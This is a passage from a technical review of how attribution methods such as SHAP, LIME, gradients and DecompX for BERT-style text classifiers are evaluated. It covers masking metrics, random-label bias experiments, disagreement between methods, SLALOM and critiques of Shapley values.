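*Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to demonstrate another reason why AOPC values from different classifiers are hard to compare. In a similar example, two classifiers read the text "superb wonderful film". The first outputs 1 if it sees either adjective and 0 otherwise. The second outputs 1 only if it sees both. We mask one, two and then all three words and average the drops.

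| Classifier | Best possible ranking | Worst possible ranking |
|---|---|---|
| either adjective is enough | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| both adjectives are necessary | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The best possible explanation of the first classifier gets the same AOPC, 0.67, as the worst possible explanation of the second. Rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that classifier fixes this, because 0.67 becomes 1 for the first classifier and 0 for the second.

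This does not affect comparisons of methods on the same classifier, so DecompX still leads. But its AOPC of 0.703 on MNLI and 0.453 on QNLI does not show that it explains the MNLI classifier better than the QNLI one. The rescaling takes a lot of computation, since finding the exact limits for a 20-token sentence could require scores for all 1,048,576 masked versions. It also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the limits come from masked texts.

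### Equal numbers of words

Some newer tests use "soft" masking, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows that this can badly skew the results, because a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, and the prediction changes less for that reason alone.

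On film reviews with the language model Llama, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for Value Zeroing to 80 for random scores. In the test that keeps the important words, random scores got 0.132, while the six established methods got between 0.032 and 0.089. Only the researchers' own method did better than random, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Random scores then fell to last place on average in the test that keeps important words. In the test that removes them, random scores still ranked in the middle on one of the two language models, at 0.499 in a range from 0.490 to 0.520. Most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text was kept or removed. The researchers can't tell whether the models need more context than that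 to do the task or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

DecompX's test avoids the original flaw by masking the same percentage of tokens for every method. The result for random scores is still a good reason to include a random ranking in any such test, though it came from experiments that used Llama and Mistral, both much larger than BERT, and did not include DecompX.

### Reviews stitched together

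*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) evaluates attribution methods without masking words. The researchers join complete sentences from different classes into one text, for example two favourable and two unfavourable film reviews in random order. If a method explains the label "positive", its positive scores should fall in the favourable sentences and its negative scores in the unfavourable ones. The researchers know where the evidence should be because they built the text, so they don't need annotators to mark words.

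The TextFocus score is the share of all attribution that has the right sign for its sentence, after dividing by sentence length. Suppose the favourable half gets +6 and −1, and the unfavourable half gets +1 and −2. Then 6 + 2 out of a total of 10 has the right sign, for a score of 0.8. Attributions with random signs would score about 0.5.

| Method (DistilBERT) | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
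| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Four other gradient-based methods | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The four unsuccessful methods include gradient times input, Gradient SHAP and the plain gradient. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the text, and is quite different from KernelSHAP. For the plain gradient, Mariotti and colleagues used the mean of the slopes, the version that also missed most planted words in BERT. The gradient norm could not have done well on this test, because it cannot give negative scores to words in the unfavourable sentences.

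Integrated gradients was among the best methods when Mariotti and colleagues kept the signs of its scores and added steps until the scores summed to within 1% of the correct total. The DecompX comparison, which used an unsigned version with ten steps, may therefore have understated how well the method can perform.

As a check, the researchers computed the scores for a DistilBERT with random weights, and the average fell from 0.91 to 0.51. They used only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. Some error remains, since a favourable review may contain criticism.

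The test is also coarse, because a method could spread its scores evenly over every word of the right sentence, including "the" and "of", and still get full marks. The stitched texts aren't quite natural, since the classifier learned from one review at a time. But when the researchers repeated one sentence several times in a text, its words ranked similarly in each copy, which suggests that the stitching does little harm. Neither DecompX nor KernelSHAP was among the six methods tested.

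### Masking methods judged by masking

A masking test is partly circular when it evaluates a method that itself works by masking. If a method hides one word at a time and ranks the words by how much the classifier's score drops, its top word is by definition the best possible choice for a test that masks one word. If SHAP and the test also replace words with the same stand-in, such as [MASK], both depend on the classifier's same odd responses to masked text. This similarity may partly explain why masking methods succeed on classifiers trained with masks.

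The extreme version of this idea is to search directly for the words that give the best test score. Hase and colleagues did this with Parallel Local Search, which starts from several random selections of words and keeps improving them. They gave every method the same amount of computation on six text datasets. Parallel Local Search beat the next best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness and 5.4 on sufficiency. Of the methods tested, which included LIME and integrated gradients, only Parallel Local Search consistently beat a search through random selections.

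These selections show a developer which words would change the prediction if masked, but they are weak evidence that the method has found anything more. Masking metrics can produce normal-looking results for classifiers that learned nothing, so a method needs other checks besides a high score.

The evaluation in *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) is circular because the method selects its heat-maps with a test similar to the one used to score it. The method compares a text's internal vectors with those of 30 reference texts and produces a heat-map from each comparison. It then removes each map's top tokens one by one, discards the maps that lower the predicted probability too little, and averages the rest. *Contrast-CAT* reports an average AOPC improvement of 1.3 times over the best competitor, but the competitors' heat-maps were not selected with a test so similar to AOPC. Comparing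 the methods on planted shortcuts would show how much of the gain is real. DecompX, SHAP and LIME were not among the competitors.

DecompX computes its scores without masking tokens, so this objection does not apply to its results. SHAP would have an advantage in a direct comparison on AOPC because it computes its scores from the same kind of masked texts that the test uses. If DecompX still matched a well-sampled SHAP, that would be stronger evidence for it than its lead over unsigned integrated gradients.

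## Classifiers trained on random labels: preferences that come from the method

A planted shortcut gives a classifier a known reason for its predictions, so researchers can check whether a method finds it. They can also train a classifier on random labels, which no word or position can predict, so a method has no good grounds for repeatedly ranking the same position first. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) ran this second experiment with six methods in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. The plain gradient had the strongest preference for certain positions in BERT, which they attribute to the method. The classifier may be partly responsible, though, because a model that has learned nothing useful can still respond more to some positions than to others.

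### Twenty tokens and nothing to learn

Kamp and colleagues generated three datasets of 20-token sequences, each with 8,000 sequences for training and 1,000 for testing. One randomly mixed "table", "the" and full stops. Another contained only full stops and commas. In the third, every sequence was a shuffled set of punctuation marks with no repeats. They then assigned the sequences to two classes at random.

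They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign that encodes positions differently, ten times each on every dataset. As expected, the classifiers did no better than guessing. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 0.33 and 0.55. If these scores are averages over both classes, a classifier that puts every text in the same class gets 0.33, so some may have done that.

For each test sequence, the researchers recorded only the token that each method ranked highest. The six methods were Partition SHAP, LIME, the plain gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input.

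Earlier work used random labels to test explanation methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared explanations of image classifiers trained on real and random labels, on the principle that an explanation should change if the labels lose their meaning. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT on SST-2 and found that the integrated gradients looked quite different for the two classifiers. Kamp and colleagues instead look for patterns that remain in the explanations when the labels are meaningless.

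### Measuring a preference

All three of their measures use the Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions P and Q. With M as the average of the two, it is

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ / Mᵢ) ).

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The measures are:

- the distance between a method's top-ranked positions, pooled over the ten runs, and an even spread over all 20 positions
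- the average distance between one method's pooled distribution and those of the other five methods
- the average distance between two runs of the same method, which is low if the preference is consistent.

The researchers calculate the same three distances for token types, to see whether a method prefers full stops to commas, for example.

If the first position gets 60% of the top ranks instead of the expected 5%, and the other positions share the rest equally, the distance from an even spread is 0.53. If the first position's share is 26%, the distance is about 0.26. With 10,000 recorded tokens, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.02.

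The table gives the distance from an even spread over positions, with BERT first and ModernBERT second in each cell.

| Method | "table", "the", full stop | Full stops and commas | Shuffled punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
| Plain gradient | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.05 |
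| Integrated gradients, not multiplied by input | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by input | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.09 |
| Average | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.06 |

In BERT, the plain gradient had the strongest position preference on all three datasets, about twice that of Partition SHAP. BERT's preferences were mostly for positions towards the end of the sequence. In ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence for full stops and commas.

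But the gradient's position preference varied. In ModernBERT, the same formula gave 0.66 on full stops and commas and only 0.05 on shuffled punctuation, so a developer can't measure the preference once and correct for it everywhere.

ModernBERT showed less position bias than BERT on two datasets and the same on the third. But its explanations favoured particular tokens more, with average distances of 0.15, 0.06 and 0.29 on the three datasets, compared with 0.05, 0.04 and 0.19 for BERT. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off between the two kinds of bias. On shuffled punctuation, part of the trade-off is arithmetic, because a strong preference for one token rules out a strong preference for one position. If a method always ranked the "#" first, its top-ranked positions would be spread evenly, since the "#" is equally likely to be anywhere. The plain gradient in ModernBERT fits this pattern,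 with a token bias of 0.56 and almost no position bias.

### Faithfulness scores near zero

Kamp and colleagues also checked sufficiency (keeping only the top-ranked token) and comprehensiveness (removing only that token), but neither metric revealed the problem with the plain gradient. On shuffled punctuation, every method scored between −0.07 and 0 on sufficiency and between 0 and 0.01 on comprehensiveness. The plain gradient scored 0.00 on both.

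A score of zero normally counts as excellent for sufficiency but useless for comprehensiveness, so the same explanations do well on one measure and badly on the other. The toy sentiment model in the previous section produced a similar conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that researchers therefore have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for.

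Kamp and colleagues conclude that neither measure can detect a biased method if the classifier has not learned its task. But the calculation they describe would give zeros however strongly the classifier reacted, because they measured the probability of the true label, which is random in these datasets. If removing a token raises the probability of one class by 0.2, it lowers that of the other by 0.2, and with random labels these changes cancel out on average. Measuring the probability of the predicted class would have been a better test. This cancellation does not easily explain the value of −0.07 for Partition SHAP on ModernBERT, so the software may have scored a different class from the one described.

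### Three sentences in six orders

The second experiment used real sentences, some of which express a cause (for example, that the make-up of the atmosphere affects how much energy escapes into space). Each text consisted of three causal or three non-causal sentences, and the classifier had to tell the two kinds of text apart. Every triple appeared in all six possible orders. Both models learned the task almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.98.

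A method that always highlights the sentence with the strongest signal should spread its top-ranked tokens evenly over the three positions, because that sentence comes first in two of the six orders, second in two and last in two. With BERT, the top-ranked tokens fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. ModernBERT's explanations were more even overall, but for causal texts Partition SHAP had a distance of 0.11 from an even spread, compared with 0.01 for LIME. Even the larger bias was modest, since a split of 44%, 33% and 23% would give a distance of 0.11.

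The selected words also varied. For BERT, LIME mostly ranked causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence" first. For ModernBERT, integrated gradients without the multiplication selected a mix of causal verbs, punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate".

An uneven spread may be correct here. All three sentences in a text have the same label, so a classifier could use only the last one and still classify every text correctly. A faithful method would then always highlight the last sentence. Replacing that sentence with one of the opposite kind would show how much the classifier relies on it.

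### Is it the method or the classifier?

Kamp and colleagues expect the biases to come from the methods and not the models, because training on these datasets doesn't reward a preference for any position. But a classifier trained on random labels may still respond more to some positions than others. BERT starts with position vectors learned in its original training, and fine-tuning on noise changes its weights in arbitrary ways. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes evidence that the way transformers encode positions can create preferences unrelated to content.

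The differences between runs also suggest that the classifiers influence which positions are preferred. The gradient involves no random sampling, so any change in its preferred positions from one training seed to the next must come from the classifiers. Averaged over all methods and datasets, the distance between two runs was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. With 1,000 recorded tokens per run, chance alone would give a distance of about 0.08.

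The evidence against the methods comes from comparing them on the same classifiers. For BERT on full stops and commas, the distance from an even spread ranged from 0.11 to 0.53, depending on the method. Kamp and colleagues argue that if the model were the only source of bias, all the methods would show it. But the plain gradient measures how sensitive BERT's output is to tiny changes in a token, while LIME measures the effect of hiding it. The output could be most sensitive to tiny changes at certain positions even if hiding a token there matters no more than hiding one elsewhere.

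Part of the difference may come from a software setting. The researchers used ferret, which computes the plain gradient with a function from Captum, a library of attribution methods. By default, this function returns absolute values, so the plain gradient's scores are unsigned, while those of the other five methods are signed. Suppose the last token always has the largest effect on the output, but pushes towards each class in half of the texts. An unsigned method would rank the last position first in every text, while a signed method that ranks tokens by their support for one class would do so in only half. If the signed method's top-ranked positions in the remaining texts were evenly spread, its distance from an even spread would be about 0.45, compared with 0.92 for the unsigned method, although both describe the classifier correctly.

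The L1 norm of the gradient, which sums the absolute slopes for each token, found planted words in BERT almost every time. This is compatible with the random-label result, because a strong signal can outweigh a position preference that decides the ranking only when there is nothing else to find. In the causal texts, where the classifiers had real signals to use, the plain gradient was not the most biased method for either model. The random-label result is therefore a better reason to distrust the gradient on predictions with weak evidence than to stop using it to find shortcuts.

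Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*. They tested four models that predict the next word, moving a ten-word window through each text so that every word appeared in every position. They then scored the positions with a gradient method related to integrated gradients. The importance of each position was nearly the same for eight different texts and for scrambled words, with correlations above 0.99. They take this as confirmation that the pattern belongs to the model, but a preference built into the method would be just as stable. They acknowledge that other attribution methods might capture different aspects of the models.

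Comparing models can sometimes rule out the method as the only cause of a pattern in the scores. *PosIR* (2026) applied the same gradient method to two models that convert documents into vectors for search, using 3,131 documents with the relevant passage near the middle. The scores peaked sharply at the very beginning for one model but were low throughout the first 20% of tokens for the other. A fixed preference in the method couldn't produce both patterns. The researchers say they would still need to remove or move tokens to establish the cause.

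The same kind of test would work for Kamp and colleagues' classifiers. One could swap a comma for a full stop at each position in turn and measure how much the output changes. If it changed most at the positions that the plain gradient favours, the gradient's preference would accurately reflect the classifier's behaviour.

### Why methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations, and 21 had often seen attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate online study, participants described an arbitrary rule for resolving such conflicts, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to resolve them, in 86% of responses.

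Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. This measure is strict, since two methods can have the same top 11 words in a different order and score zero. Ignoring order, the plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words.

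*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely et al., 2022) used Kendall's tau to compare how attribution methods rank all the words in a text. Tau is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For DistilBERT, most values were close to zero. In one film-review sentence, nearly every method highlighted "technically", yet the average tau was 0.01. Tau counts every pair equally, so the order of unimportant words affects it a lot. If two methods agree on the top word of a 20-word sentence and order the rest at random, tau is only 0.1 on average.

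A developer can still learn something from such a conflict if the methods answer the same question. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share a value function, baseline, path and way of altering the input. They recommend checking for other causes in this order:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output, such as the logit of the same class, and score the same units of text.
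2. Compare their baselines and their treatment of absent words.
3. Measure the approximation error of each method, for example by running it again with many more samples.
4. If none of these explains the conflict, report a real disagreement.

This is good advice, and the comparison of the plain gradient with Partition SHAP fails at the second step because the gradient has no baseline. But the principle goes a little too far. Neely and colleagues applied two approximations of SHAP, one based on integrated gradients and one on DeepLIFT, to two networks trained on SST-2. Agreement between the approximations, measured by tau, was 0.81 for an LSTM and 0.04 for DistilBERT. Each approximation made the same choices for both networks, so the change in agreement must be at least partly due to the networks. On a linear model with the same baseline, the two methods would give identical scores. Low agreement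 can therefore be a sign that a classifier is far from linear, or that one method's rules don't suit it.

### Different words in the same phrase

Some disagreements between attribution methods are less serious than they look, because the methods pick different words from the same phrase. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) examines explanations of a DistilBERT classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In nearly 2,000 two-word phrases such as "the ships", the plain gradient, gradient times input, Partition SHAP and LIME each ranked at least one of the two words among its top four tokens. The plain gradient's top four included the noun in 99% of these phrases. In about half of those, the top four for gradient times input included "the".

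Counting whole phrases instead of tokens raised the average agreement between methods from 0.61 to 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 means no overlap and 1 means identical choices. Chance agreement is slightly higher for phrases, but the margin above chance still grew from 0.07 to 0.12.

Gradient times input and both versions of integrated gradients also gave about 10% of their top four places to punctuation. The researchers suspect that these methods can locate the right part of a sentence without identifying the exact word. If so, a developer who wants to know which part of a sentence mattered would learn nearly as much from "the" as from "ships". But grouping words into phrases can hide a shortcut. In the beer reviews with random labels described earlier, the article was the only word that predicted the label, and a method that chose the noun beside it would have been wrong.

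### The odd one out

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens cautiously suggest that when most methods agree, they are more likely to be faithful than a method that disagrees with them, because a result is more credible if researchers can reproduce it by different means. In their experiment, the outliers were gradient times input and integrated gradients without the multiplication by the input. The plain gradient agreed fairly well with Partition SHAP and LIME.

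The random-label experiment offers some support for this idea. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method furthest from the others also had the strongest position preference, and in four of them it had the strongest token preference. But here the plain gradient was the outlier in five of the six combinations, so the position results are not independent confirmations.

They also follow partly from the geometry. In BERT, on full stops and commas, the distance from an even spread was 0.53 for the plain gradient and averaged 0.26 for the other five methods. By the triangle inequality, the plain gradient must then be at least 0.27 from the others on average, whatever the direction of their preferences.

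The figures for full stops and commas also show how the rule can fail:

| Method | BERT: distance from even spread | BERT: distance from other methods | ModernBERT: distance from even spread | ModernBERT: distance from other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
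| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

In ModernBERT, LIME had the weakest position preference but was the second-furthest from the other methods. In BERT, the same was true of integrated gradients without the multiplication. A method can differ from the others because it lacks a preference they share, as well as because it has one of its own. In both models, discarding the two most unusual methods would have removed both the most and the least biased.

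Agreement between methods has a similar weakness, because methods can share a flaw. LIME and Partition SHAP both feed the classifier masked texts, so the same odd response to a mask can distort both explanations. Developers can also train a model so that different methods' explanations of it agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something to control during training. If two methods agree on such a model, the agreement may result from the training objective, and it is little evidence of how reliable the methods are on other models.

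Agreement between methods is more convincing when the methods work differently. If the gradient and LIME both rank an actor's name first, a preference for certain positions or a strange response to masks is unlikely to explain both results. A developer can then move the name elsewhere in the review and run both methods again. If the top rank stays at the old position, the name probably didn't cause it.

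## What one score per word cannot express

In the review "not bad", the Shapley values are +1 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Neither number reveals that each word reverses the other's effect. The classifier scored "not" alone at −1 and "bad" alone at −2, so if the effects simply added up, "not bad" would score −3. It scored +1. The difference is the interaction between the words:

v("not bad") − v("not") − v("bad") + v(∅) = 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4.

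The interaction is larger than the effect of either word alone. With z = 1 for a visible word and 0 for a hidden one, the whole game is

v = −z_not − 2z_bad + 4 z_not z_bad.

Shapley values give each word its own effect plus half of the interaction, so "not" gets −1 + 2 = 1 and "bad" gets −2 + 2 = 0.

### Different games with the same scores

Nobody can work back from the Shapley values to the interaction. If the blank text scores 0 and the full review +1, the values are +1 and 0 whenever "not" alone scores exactly one point more than "bad" alone. Three such games are:

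| "not" alone | "bad" alone | Interaction | Effect of removing "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | +4 | score falls by 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no change |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | score rises by 2 |

A developer who sees a 0 for "bad" cannot tell which of these classifiers produced it. The problem gets worse as the text gets longer. For a thirteen-token review, SHAP reduces the scores of thousands of partial versions to thirteen numbers.

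### Transformers that average instead of adding

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that this mismatch is built into transformers. An additive model gives each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and adds the weights up:

F(t) = b + w₁(t₁) + … + w_T(t_T).

LIME fits a formula that adds up one score for each word present in the text. People often read SHAP scores the same way, as if removing a token with a score of 0.5 would lower the output by 0.5.

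The proof uses texts that repeat one word. Attention weights always sum to 1, so in a text with k copies of "perfect", each copy gets a weight of 1/k. The copies all contribute the same vector, so their average is the same for any k. The network therefore returns the same output for "perfect" as for "perfect perfect", whereas an additive model would add another weight for the second copy. The same argument applies to each layer of a deeper network. The only additive functions that a transformer can represent are constants and functions that depend on the first token alone.

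The proof ignores position embeddings and treats [CLS] as an ordinary token. In a real BERT, [CLS] always comes first, so the text never consists of identical tokens, and the share of attention that goes to [CLS] shrinks as the text grows, which gives the network a way to count positions. If every position gets equal attention, [CLS]'s share is 1 divided by the number of positions. The network can also compute the sum of the word weights divided by that number, and dividing this average by [CLS]'s share recovers the sum. Leemann and colleagues argue that no network of realistic size could undo the averaging for every possible text, because there are too many. But a network that approximates this division would not have to learn each text separately.

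The theorem also depends on comparing texts of different lengths. When software replaces hidden words with [MASK], every copy has the same length, so an average over the positions is a sum divided by a constant. The proof is therefore a stronger objection to additive explanations based on deleting words than to those based on masking them.

The experiments are more convincing evidence about real models. Leemann and colleagues gave ten words weights from −1.5 to +1.5, generated random texts averaging 15 words, and drew the labels so that the log-odds equalled the sum of the weights. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts. When they fed the models longer and longer repetitions of "perfect", the outputs stayed almost flat, while those of a simple fully connected network rose roughly as they should. Such repetitions are very rare in the training data, so the flat outputs may partly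 reflect poor extrapolation. KernelSHAP scored "perfect" too high in short texts and too low in long ones, although the word's true weight was always 1.5.

A four-layer BERT produced these log-odds:

| Text | BERT's output |
|---|---|
| "perfect" | 2.5 |
| "perfect perfect" | 2.5 |
| "worst" | −2.6 |
| "worst worst" | −2.5 |
| "worst perfect" | 0.0 |

With no offset, the first four rows require an additive model to give "worst" −2.6 in first position and "perfect" 0 in second position. It would then predict −2.6 for "worst perfect", far from the actual 0.0. (The paper prints +2.6, which is the prediction for the reverse order.)

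### Two scores per word

Leemann and colleagues propose describing each token with two numbers. Its value v is the output when it is the only word, and its importance s determines how much weight it gets beside other words. Their model, SLALOM, computes a weighted average:

F(t) = α₁v₁ + … + α_T v_T, where αᵢ = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + … + e^s_T).

SLALOM gives "perfect" a value of 2.5 and "worst" a value of −2.6, with equal importance, so it predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect", which is almost exactly right. In a real film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

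To test SLALOM, the researchers removed up to ten tokens from a text and used each explanation to predict the change in output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, AttnLRP. Some of this advantage may come from sampling. The researchers fitted the more accurate version of SLALOM to copies with only a few tokens missing, much like the test texts, whereas SHAP scores also depend on nearly blank copies.

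The second number helped less with ranking. In a masking-style test where lower is better, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032 over three film-review classifiers, compared with 0.041 for AttnLRP and 0.094 for LIME. On BERT alone, LIME did almost as well as SLALOM. With 5,000 samples, SLALOM took 3.8 seconds per text and SHAP took 11.6. These classifiers had only two layers, so the results may not hold for a standard twelve-layer BERT.

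For this ranking, the researchers combined the two numbers into v × e^s. They derive this product from the slope of the output as a token fades out, but the slope they calculate is αᵢ(vᵢ − F), where F is the text's score. The two formulas rank tokens differently unless F is zero. In a text that scores 2, a token with a value of 1 pulls the average down, yet its combined score is positive. The full SLALOM formula is the better choice for estimating what removing a word would do.

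SLALOM also cannot represent "not bad". Any weighted average of the two words' values, −1 and −2, lies between them, so no choice of importance gives the phrase a score of +1. For the same reason, two words of praise can never score higher together than the stronger one alone. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases. It models how words compete for attention, but representing negation would also require an interaction term.

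### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on using attributions to answer questions about one feature near the actual input, such as whether a small increase in it would raise the output or leave it unchanged. The theorem applies to every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

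Suppose a user has some rule for turning attributions into a yes-or-no answer. Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour that is present, and its specificity is the probability of ruling out one that is absent, each measured on the model for which the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, whatever the rule,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin flip scores 0.5 on each and so does equally well.

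The theorem has two main conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, with some baseline values outside the region the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that region with straight-line pieces outside it, as networks with ReLU activations can.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model A always returns 5. Model B returns 5 at the baseline, falls to 2 halfway, then climbs steadily through 5 at the input and keeps rising. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 0 for both models, even though B responds strongly to small changes near the input and A ignores the feature. By changing the function outside the region of interest, we can pair any local behaviour with any attribution. Linearity extends the construction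 to models with many features.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails on most trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, but no text classifiers. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

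The construction doesn't carry over directly to masked words, because a word is either hidden or visible. If a text had only one word, completeness would make its score equal to the drop when it is hidden. But with two words, interactions create the same ambiguity, as the three "not bad" games show. The theorem applies more directly to integrated gradients because embeddings are continuous, but a small change to an embedding rarely produces another real word.

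SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what users can conclude from SHAP's scores. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to check whether changing ten pixels by 5% can shift the output by more than 1%, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms. Even that assumes the output never changes faster than the input. Text often requires far fewer queries. Two are enough to see what deleting "bad" does to a prediction, and 1,024 cover every combination of keeping or deleting ten suspicious words. Attributions can still help a developer choose which words to test.

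### High scores for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object to Shapley values even when they are computed exactly. Their example is a small decision tree with four yes-or-no features. As a spam filter, it would flag a message only if the sender is unknown and exactly one of three trigger words appears. Suppose a message from an unknown sender contains none of these words, so the filter lets it through.

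The absence of the three trigger words guarantees this result, whoever the sender is. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features that guarantees the prediction and from which nothing can be dropped. The only such set here consists of the three absent words, so the sender is irrelevant.

The Shapley calculation averages the output over all possible values of the hidden features. The filter flags 3 of the 16 possible messages, so the starting value is 3/16.

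| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| unknown sender | no | +0.172 |
| each absent trigger word | yes | −0.120 |

The irrelevant feature, the unknown sender, has the largest score in absolute terms. The score still has meaning, because knowing that the sender is unknown doubles the average chance of a flag, from 3/16 to 3/8. The signs also show that the unknown sender counts towards a flag, while the absent words count towards the actual result.

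Marques-Silva and Huang reject the defence based on signs, because the sender plays no part in either securing or changing the prediction. They also checked every input of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, and found cases where the signs don't help:

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
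| irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The percentages of functions look alarming partly because a function is counted if even one of its 16 inputs is a bad case. The last column, calculated from the published counts, better reflects the risk for a single explanation.

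The toy sentiment model from the first section has the same problem. The words "very good" guarantee the model's score of 0.9, so "nice" is irrelevant in this sense, yet "nice" has a higher Shapley value than "very".

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables, so the problem is not limited to tiny classifiers like these. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the demand for more realistic examples by arguing that the vast number of counterexamples is sufficient evidence. The counterexamples do refute any guarantee that relevant features will rank higher, but a count of Boolean functions is weak evidence of how often BERT explanations go wrong.

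The main defence of Shapley values is that the value function is at fault. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues this and sets out properties that a better value function should have. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses one that only requires deciding whether the visible features are sufficient for the prediction. If a set of features has value 1 when it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, each absent trigger word in the spam example gets 1/3 and the sender gets 0. In the toy sentiment model, "very" and "good" get 1/2 each and "nice" gets 0.

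This works well for small classifiers with explicit rules but would be very hard to apply to BERT. With a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 27 trillion ways to fill just three hidden positions. Some strange combination would probably change almost any prediction, so hardly any partial text would guarantee the result. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* acknowledges that its value functions are at least as hard to compute as the usual ones, and offers simple changes to the SHAP software that give some of the desired properties. For a text classifier, keeping the averages is more practical, as long as readers don't treat them as a list of the words that guaranteed the prediction.

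### Scoring pairs and phrases

Other methods give interactions their own scores. The Shapley interaction index measures the interaction of tokens i and j in each partial text and averages the results:

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ].

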